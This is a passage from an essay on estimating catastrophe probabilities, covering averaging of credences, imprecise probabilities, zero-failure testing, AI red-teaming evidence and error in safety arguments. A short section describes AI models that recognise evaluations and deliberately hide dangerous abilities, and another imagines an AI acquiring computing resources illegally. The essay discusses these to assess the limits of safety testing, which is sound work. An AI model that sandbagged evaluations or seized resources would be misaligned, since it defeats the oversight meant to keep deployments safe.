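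The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds. Several readers objected that fair odds come from the arithmetic mean. One imagined a game that the player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal credence in each. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and a player who does not know which should say 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the game is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, and a player who used it would turn the game down.

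Another reader found an inconsistency in Bates's results. According to them, there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. That case alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which therefore cannot be 1.6%.

The geometric mean also depends on how finely somebody chooses to divide up the uncertainty. A third example from the discussion concerns an overall risk of 10%, which we can describe in several ways:

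| Description of the same 10% risk | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of 9.9% and 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Equal chances of 1% and 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 90% chance of 0.1% and 10% chance of 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

Someone could move from one row to another just by thinking about different causes of the disaster, without learning anything about whether it will happen. A betting price should not fall from 10% to 0.3% for that reason.

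Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that his main point was about the distribution. If we probably live in a low-risk world but might live in a very dangerous one, a strategy designed for a medium risk could be wrong in both. He compared this to a house with an average fire risk of 10% a year. If houses wired by one electrician burn at a rate of 50% a year and all others at 1%, the owner should find out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for doing research before deciding, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% when the decision can't wait.

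Even the share of low-risk worlds is less reliable than it looks, because Bates asked for single probabilities. As one reader pointed out, a respondent might answer 50% because they believe we live in a medium-risk world, where survival depends on something like a coin toss, or because they think the problem is equally likely to be very easy or nearly hopeless. The survey records the same answer in both cases. The simulated distribution therefore shows how respondents disagree, but little about how uncertain each of them is.

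### Pooling people is a different problem

Combining estimates from several people requires deciding how much weight to give each one and whether they rest on the same evidence. Averaging over one person's uncertainty between models doesn't require a separate choice of weights, because that person's credences in the models are the weights.

The geometric mean of odds has a better case here. If everyone updates on the same new evidence, it gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling. One of its advocates, in the discussion of Bates's essay, said it also did better than the arithmetic mean in two large comparisons of forecasts. But he recommended the arithmetic mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, which is the developer's situation.

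Two more figures that Bates gave in reply to readers help to separate the effects. He multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different people:

| How the answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Mixing removes any tendency for the same person to be optimistic or pessimistic at every step, and it reduces the result by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8, though missing answers may account for part of that reduction. The type of average changes the result by a factor of about 6 to 7.5. Most of the gap between 17.3% and 1.6% therefore comes from using the geometric mean, not from treating the uncertainty in each step more carefully.

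Sometimes neither average is suitable. Lohn considers two hypothetical experts who give 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles, a figure between the two is reasonable, such as the 17.4% given by the geometric mean of the odds. But if each has independent evidence and would otherwise have said 50%, combining their estimates with Bayes' theorem gives 4.2%. This is lower than either estimate because each expert has found separate reasons to doubt that the catastrophe will happen. A developer might pool its advisers' estimates for each model in one of these ways, but it should still then take the arithmetic mean across the models.

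### One credence and its resilience

A range around a frequency is easy to understand because the frequency has a true value that is either inside the range or outside it. A range around a degree of belief, such as Irving's 10% to 90%, is harder to interpret.

One view is that a person has a single precise credence, and the range describes how far new evidence might move it. In *Resiliency, Propensities, and Causal Necessity* (1977), Brian Skyrms measured a credence's resilience as 1 minus the largest change that learning a fact from a chosen set could cause. For the developer, learning which model is correct would move the credence from 0.1009% to either 0.001% or 1%. The larger change is about 0.9 percentage points, so the resilience is 0.991. That is close to the maximum of 1, even though the credence could rise about tenfold or fall about a hundredfold. For small probabilities, it is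 therefore more useful to express the change as a ratio.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving the precise estimate and saying how much it would probably change after more thought. His example is a forecaster who says 0.37 but expects an hour's thought to move the estimate up or down by a factor of 2. Rounding it to "roughly 0.4" would discard information without showing how unsure the forecaster is.

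A rational person's expected future credence must equal their present one, even if they will probably revise it in a particular direction. The developer has a 90% chance of revising its estimate downward when it learns which model is correct. It can't rationally lower the estimate in advance, because the 10% chance of a larger upward revision exactly balances the 90% chance of a smaller downward one.

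Resilience also depends on which facts count. If the outcome is included, every credence can move to 0 or 1, so none is resilient. Pearl therefore excludes an event's consequences and considers only its causes and the causes of what people have observed. In his example, a clinic's records give a patient a 10% chance of stomach cancer. A doctor's questions may reveal another explanation for the symptoms. If the patient refuses to answer, further questioning will not change the 10%, but the doctor should not feel more confident in it. Similarly, if a developer cannot test a model before release, their estimate is not more reliable just because it will not change.

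### A set of credences

Other philosophers deny that weak evidence always supports one precise credence. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and James Joyce's *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Joyce's defenders often compare the set to a committee. The person considers one event more likely than another only if every member agrees. The statistician Peter Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), interprets the ends of an event's probability range as prices. The lower end is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper end is the lowest price at which that person would sell one.

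This view addresses a weakness in the running example, where the developer's 90% and 10% are themselves guesses. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why someone who is unsure of a probability should be certain of the probabilities one level up. It adds that a small error at the higher level can change a decision just as easily. In the example, the mean crosses the 0.05% threshold when credence in the second model is about 4.9%. If the developer can say only that this credence is between 1% and 30%, the catastrophe probability is between 0.011% and 0.301%, and the expected loss from release is between 0.22 and 6.01 units. The loss from delay is 1 unit, which falls within that range, so the developer needs a further rule to choose between release and delay.

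Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that there is no satisfactory rule for making decisions with an imprecise credence. Suppose you know that you will be offered two bets on a hypothesis, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it is irrational to refuse both. A person with a precise credence would never refuse both, because the first bet is favorable at any credence below 60% and the second at any credence above 40%. But if your credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%, each bet is favorable at some probabilities in the range and unfavorable at others, so a permissive rule would let you refuse both.

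You could avoid this by planning both choices together. Elga replies that once you have refused the first bet, you are in the same position as someone who was offered only the second. If you care only about money, it is hard to explain why that person can rationally refuse the second bet and you can't. This is a serious problem for the permissive rule, but I don't think it proves that everyone already has precise credences. Elga's argument is about how a rational person should choose, and the evidence may still not determine which precise number that person ought to have.

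### Belief and plausibility

Lohn prefers to replace the single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), the certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief equals *C*, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe. Plausibility equals 1 − *N*, the portion that the evidence against the catastrophe has not ruled out. He calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*).

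| Case | [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with three hidden faces | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with great ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The two experts give the same probability, but one has substantial evidence on each side and the other has almost none. Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could have the same belief in a catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they do not know.

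This distinction is useful, but the probability in the last row of the table depends mostly on the convention for converting the triplet. Lohn's formula gives 25% because it divides the ignorance between the two outcomes in the same 1 to 3 ratio as the tiny amount of evidence. Splitting the ignorance equally would give 49.9%. With no evidence at all, the formula becomes 0/0. An expert whose triplet is almost entirely ignorance therefore has no clear probability to use in the expected-loss calculation.

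Combining experts' estimates creates a further problem, because the same two numbers can give very different results depending on how the experts treat the remaining probability. Lohn's experts assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe. If they have no evidence against it and are ignorant about the rest, the standard method, Dempster's rule, gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they treat the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, the same rule gives 4.2%.

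Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' certainties, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1. In 1979, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which this goes badly wrong. One doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumor. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis they share, so the rule rescales its product of 0.0001 to 1, making the tumor certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely. Yager's rule, which Lohn also presents, counts the conflict as ignorance instead and gives a belief of 0.01% in the tumor. Lohn acknowledges as an important shortcoming that different rules can produce strange and varied results.

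Pearl makes a different objection, that the gap between belief and plausibility cannot replace a statement of resilience because it measures missing evidence about the probabilities. Suppose a faulty machine produces 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. Because these proportions are known, the probability, belief and plausibility of heads are all 50%. Yet one toss of a coin would drastically change the estimate for its next toss.

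### Whether the evidence can settle on one number

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power need not agree on the probability of some disasters. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits are direct evidence about it. The essay claims that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because a framework that predicts disaster and one that predicts safety can both fit all the evidence so far.

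The argument uses Bayes' theorem, under which the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one framework than under the other. If it stays close to 1, the odds stay close to where they started. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 60% on one group of theories and 1% on another. Someone who gives the first group 90% credence gets a total of 54.1%, and someone who gives it 10% gets 6.9%. As long as both groups predict the evidence equally well, more data will not bring these two people into agreement.

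The starting odds may depend on which explanations a framework makes simple. The essay compares frameworks to programming languages. The same theory can be short in one language and long in another, so an ideal reasoner who favors shorter theories will favor different ones depending on the language. This effect is limited because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed length to a theory, but the limit may be too high to be useful.

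New evidence can even widen disagreement. If an AI finds many unknown software vulnerabilities, one person may raise their estimate because they conclude that its abilities are outrunning human control, while another lowers theirs because they expect the scare to bring better regulation. Defining the disaster as the permanent loss of humanity's potential also creates a problem, because no finite period of observation can rule out a later recovery. Any practical test for that outcome will therefore misclassify some futures.

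The essay shows mathematically what follows if the likelihood ratio stays near 1, but not that the ratio does stay near 1 for AI. It claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting odds unchanged, which cannot be true of every forecast of doom. Williams's 70% chance of extinction within three years implies a 30% chance of surviving them, whereas a forecaster who expects a 1% risk puts survival at 99%. Three safe years would therefore shift the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of 3.3. A reader also objected that existing knowledge about algorithms, economics and politics already bears on the dispute. The author correctly replied that having a lot of data is not enough unless the rival theories predict it differently, but did not establish how often they do.

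The essay's remedy is for people with rival frameworks to agree on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human help. If they disagree about how likely this is, seeing whether it happens gives them evidence about the frameworks before any catastrophe. If they don't agree beforehand on the direction of the update, each side can treat the same event as support for its own view.

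## What a record without failures can prove

Often the only direct evidence about a catastrophe's probability is that the catastrophe has not happened yet. A developer may have released ten AI models without causing one, or run thousands of tests on a new model without seeing a dangerous answer. A clean record is evidence of safety, but for rare catastrophes it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

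### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* safe trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper bound on *p*, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) popularized it among doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no disastrous complications in more than 30 patients.

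The result is a bound with 95% confidence, meaning that if *p* were above the bound, a record this long without failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that *p* is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the different values of *p* were before the record was observed.

For a developer with ten harmless releases, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%. Lowering the bound to the 0.05% threshold in the running example would take about 6,000 comparable releases, or 500 years at one a month.

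Counting clean queries instead of clean releases does not reduce the testing a developer needs. If a release will answer *N* queries and each has a small, independent probability *q* of causing the catastrophe, the probability for the whole release is about *N* × *q*. With a billion queries, keeping that probability below 0.0005 requires *q* to be below 0.0005/1,000,000,000, or 5 in 10 trillion. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 6 trillion clean tests, which would last 190 years at 1,000 tests a second. That is 6,000 times the number of queries the release will answer in use.

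The developer needs fewer tests if it tests only the queries that could lead to disaster. If one query in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, there will be 1,000 such attempts during the release. The limit on the probability of catastrophe per attempt is then 5 in 10 million, and 6 million clean tests are enough. The number falls further if harmful answers rarely lead to catastrophe. The developer needs 6,000 clean tests if 0.1% of harmful answers do, and 600,000 if 10% do. It cannot find out which of these percentages is right by testing the model's answers.

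### How the starting belief changes the answer

In the running example, ten harmless releases in a row would be about 90% likely if the risk were 1% and nearly 100% likely if it were 0.001%. By Bayes' theorem, ten such releases lower the developer's credence in the higher risk only from 10% to 9.1%, and its mean probability from 0.101% to 0.092%. The mean falls below the threshold after 77 harmless releases.

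The rule of three requires about 6,000 releases because it puts a 95% upper bound below the threshold, whereas the developer's decision depends on the mean. The developer has also ruled out every probability other than 0.001% and 1%. A developer who can't justify that might choose a default prior, meaning a standard distribution of belief before seeing the record. The uniform prior treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its mean after *n* harmless releases is 1/(*n* + 2), so it takes 1,998 of them to bring the mean down to the threshold. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.5/(*n* + 1), so it takes 999. Hardly anyone holds the beliefs these priors describe, because both start with a 50% chance that the next release causes a catastrophe, even though statisticians call them "noninformative".

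In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for using real prior knowledge instead. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a substance that radiologists inject before a scan causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new substance has caused no reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old substance's risk. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

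This improvement depends heavily on the shape of the prior. If the new substance were just as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of 167 patients in a row avoiding a reaction, so the record is weak evidence against that possibility. The mean still falls by a factor of seven because the prior gives most of its weight to risks very close to zero and a little to risks of 1% or more, which the record makes much less likely.

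Winkler and colleagues also show that an upper bound is not always the cautious choice, because overstating a test's false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The program had already recorded about 13,000 correct negatives. If her doctors had used the upper bound from the rule of three as the false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. The mean of Winkler and colleagues' own distribution, 1 false positive in 14,000, gives 5.3%.

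### Using the worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favorable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least this safe requires 275 million miles without a fatality.

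Suppose the engineers aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it. This confidence might come from simulations and from checks on the car's simpler safety systems. The worst prior puts the full 90% exactly at the engineers' goal, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because clean miles take longest to rule out an unacceptable rate that is only slightly too high. If *θ* is the assessor's initial confidence, *g* the goal and *b* the human rate, the confidence after *n* clean miles is

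*θ*(1 − *g*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles if *θ* is 90%, and after 476 million if *θ* is 10%. No number of miles can justify claiming that the car is safer than the goal, because the assessor has allowed that its rate might equal the goal.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another. For example, if the developer is 90% confident that the probability is at most 0.001%, the worst prior for the mean puts 90% of its weight at 0.001% and the other 10% at whichever single value makes the mean highest after the clean record. With no releases, that value is 100% and the mean is about 10%. After 80 harmless releases, the value is about 1.3% and the mean is just below 0.05%.

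| Developer's starting belief | Quantity brought below 0.05% | Harmless releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on 0.001%, 10% on 1% | Mean | 77 |
| 90% confident of at most 0.001%, worst case otherwise | Mean | 80 |
| Jeffreys prior | Mean | 999 |
| Uniform prior | Mean | 1,998 |
| 10% confident of at most 0.001%, worst case otherwise | Mean | About 2,200 |
| None stated | 95% upper bound | About 6,000 |

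Assuming the worst value instead of 1% adds only three releases to the developer's original 77, because 1% is already close to the worst. Reducing the initial confidence from 90% to 10% adds more than 2,000 releases. The developer therefore needs good evidence for the 90%, and a short record without failures cannot provide it.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to predictions. They calculate the lowest probability that software will handle its next *m* demands without failing, across all the priors that fit. In one comparison, the assessor wants a 99% probability that the next 46 demands succeed. With a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 failure-free demands. The conservative calculation requires 46,861, because it uses only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three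 ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000.

The tenfold difference comes from how each prior spreads its weight within the ranges. The uniform prior spreads nearly all of it over failure rates up to 100%, and a fairly short run without failures rules out most of those rates. The worst prior puts the same weight at a rate of about 1 in 4,200, which takes far more failure-free demands to rule out.

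After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Assessors rarely need this calculation for catastrophic failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that engineers normally redesign a robot after such a failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete. The remaining records therefore almost always contain no failures. A more cautious assessor would keep the failure in the record and assume that the redesign had no effect.

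### Clean results from AI red-teaming

AI developers test models before release by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change someone's mind about a model. She compares a dangerous rate of harmful answers, *d*, with an acceptable rate, *a*, which she sets at half of *d*. If *n* prompts produce no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio of the dangerous rate to the acceptable one is [(1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*)]^*n*. A ratio near 1 means that the test provides almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

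AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, a run with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. That should lower a 50% credence that the model is dangerous only to about 44%. A run with one harmful answer would also be weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.54. But if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run with no harmful answers lowers the credence from 50% to about 7%.

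Kaur also works out how many clean prompts would justify a release if deploying a dangerous model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay. Someone who starts at even odds then needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less:

| Dangerous rate | Acceptable rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test sets she examines has 2,100 prompts. The requirements would still be about half as large if she set the acceptable rate at zero instead of half the dangerous rate, so that choice is not the main reason they are so high. Her cost ratio of 100 differs from the loss ratio of 2,000 in the running example because a dangerous model does not always cause a catastrophe.

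If testing more than 100,000 independent prompts is impractical, even a test with no failures cannot halve the odds for dangerous rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, but the limit calculated above, 5 in 10 million per serious attempt at misuse, is nearly 30 times lower. Testing more prompts of the same kind is therefore not a realistic way to show that a model meets that limit.

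A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones might provide stronger evidence. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that team has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Matching that ratio would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a dangerous rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. The success rates in these examples are invented. To measure the rate for dangerous models, a developer has to run the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result.

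### Dependent trials

All these calculations treat the trials as independent, but test prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers then rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

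Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the assessor thinks there is any chance that the tests are positively correlated, their worst-case confidence that the system meets this target rises at first but eventually falls as failure-free tests accumulate.

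A few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident in a system than none, because a very long run without failures can be evidence that the test results aren't independent. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has only about a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests in a row. A worse system could pass them all if its results are so closely linked that one success guarantees the rest. In practice, this might happen because the tests are too easy or because the testers fail to notice failures.

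Salako and Zhao find an exception for systems simple enough to have no faults, such as some that shut down nuclear reactors. A perfect system always passes, so longer testing never counts against it, but the worst-case confidence still has a ceiling. If an assessor assigns a 70% probability to the system being perfect and 10% to positive correlation, the ceiling is about 87.5%. They do not extend this exception to self-driving cars, whose machine-learning software nobody can expect to be perfect.

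### Tests unlike real use

A test without failures shows nothing about real use unless the test is similar enough to real use. All the danger could come from a kind of request that is common in real use but missing from the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is weak evidence about catastrophic misuse, because the queries came from ordinary users rather than attackers. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

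In the self-driving case, a small doubt about similarity can add millions of miles of testing. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers there. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe in a second city, the car needs no further testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is only 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles in the second city, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineers' goal applied only to the first city.

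The same calculation applies when the car stays in one city but its software changes. AI developers are in this position with every new model, since their earlier releases were different and often less capable systems.

### Models that recognize a test

Some AI models can detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform on it. If a dangerous model has a 50% chance of recognizing the tests and behaving safely throughout, it has at least a 50% chance of a clean result, however many prompts the developer uses. The likelihood ratio for a clean result, comparing a dangerous model with a safe one, therefore cannot fall below 0.5.

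In the running example, clean tests could at best lower the developer's credence in the 1% risk from 10% to 5.3%. The mean probability would still be 0.054%, so the developer should still delay. Delay remains the right choice whenever the chance of such concealment is above about 46%. Checking the test on another model may not reveal the problem, because if that model doesn't hide its abilities, the test will seem more sensitive than it is.

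### Disasters that leave no observers

If an earlier release had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to examine the record. Everyone who examines it therefore finds it clean, whether the risk per release was 0.001% or 1%. The rule of three assumes that a dangerous process would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, but people alive to read the record would find it clean 100% of the time.

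Survival can still be evidence of safety. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the guns held blanks, even though he could never have observed his own death. In the same way, the developer could calculate in advance that humanity has a 46% chance of surviving 77 releases if each carries a 1% risk of extinction, and a 99.9% chance if each carries a 0.001% risk. After humanity survives all 77, it seems right to give more credence to the lower risk. This reasoning is less secure for people born later who would never have existed if the disaster had happened, because they had no earlier estimate to update. Smaller accidents and near misses largely avoid this problem because people survive to count them.

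## The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

Suppose the authors of a safety report calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a billion. They may have used the wrong theory, left out something important or made an arithmetic mistake, and their figure does not include the chance that they did. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), it is only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

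P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

This is the same weighted average that the developer in the running example takes across two models. Here, though, "the argument is flawed" is not a worked-out model, so nobody has calculated a probability for it.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is just under 1 in a billion, but the second is 1 in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the calculated one. Improving the calculation from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would change almost nothing. The result depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails:

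| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate. Someone who accepts Yampolskiy's 99.9%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is flawed and would say 10% if it were, should say about 95%. Doubt almost always raises tiny estimates because they are already so close to zero.

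### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for rough error rates in published research. Journals retract few biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher. The rate could also be lower in physics than in medicine.

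An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and Ord and colleagues consider 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate for risk analysts. A model failed in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

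None of these rates comes from catastrophe assessments, which may receive more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. Still, the rates make it hard to believe that the error rate for such assessments is anywhere near as low as 1 in a billion.

### If the argument is flawed

A catastrophe can still be unlikely even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If the flaw removes all the argument's value as evidence, P(*X*|not *A*) is roughly the probability that an informed person would have given the catastrophe without the argument. That person can still consider whether there is a plausible mechanism, how many unlikely conditions it requires, and how often similar fears have proved justified. If every misprint counts as a flaw, flaws are common but rarely dangerous, so an analyst must use the same definition of a flaw when estimating P(not *A*) and P(*X*|not *A*).

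For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the error term must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(*X*|not *A*) must be below 0.15%. They think assuming such a low value without a substantive argument is overly bold. But assuming a higher value needs a reason too, and physicists may have other grounds for thinking a disaster unlikely. The calculation shows that a safety case needs an estimate of P(*X*|not *A*), but it doesn't show that this probability is high.

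The developer faces a less extreme version of the same problem. Suppose new evidence convinces it that the first of its two models, which gives a risk of 0.001%, is the right one, but there is still a 1% chance that the whole analysis is flawed. The overall probability stays below the 0.05% threshold only if the risk under a flawed analysis is below about 4.9%.

One objection is that the error term could be used to justify any fear, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply doesn't work for a fear with a specific mechanism, such as a collider creating a dangerous particle, so somebody has to estimate the probability in those cases.

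Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) warns that the severity of an outcome is weak evidence of its probability. The formula is consistent with this because it doesn't include the size of the loss. A tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can still dominate a decision, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses this worry for AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That reply is fair only if those claims are well supported.

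People can also attach a probability to an argument that contains none. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examines Arthur Compton's account of the first nuclear test. In the published interview, the acceptable chance of destroying the world was three in a million, nine times the one in three million that The Guardian reported. The physicists gave strong reasons why the atmosphere would not ignite, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

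### The collider safety reports

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Critics feared the collisions might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A long-lived strangelet with a negative charge might absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth.

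Physicists tried to bound this risk using cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the survival of the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to protect it. Their upper bound on the probability of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years depends on which lunar collisions count as similar:

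| Collisions on the Moon | Energy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron | An earlier, weaker accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold or similar nuclei with iron | An earlier, weaker accelerator | 2 in a million |
| Iron with iron | RHIC | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar nuclei with iron | RHIC | No useful bound |

The case most like the real experiment has no bound. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously because they thought iron was heavy enough and expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies.

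The table's figures also rest on the assumption that some strangelets made on the Moon would survive. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies off at high speed and may break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered collisions between two cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. They used the observed rate of such explosions to calculate an upper bound equivalent to 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years.

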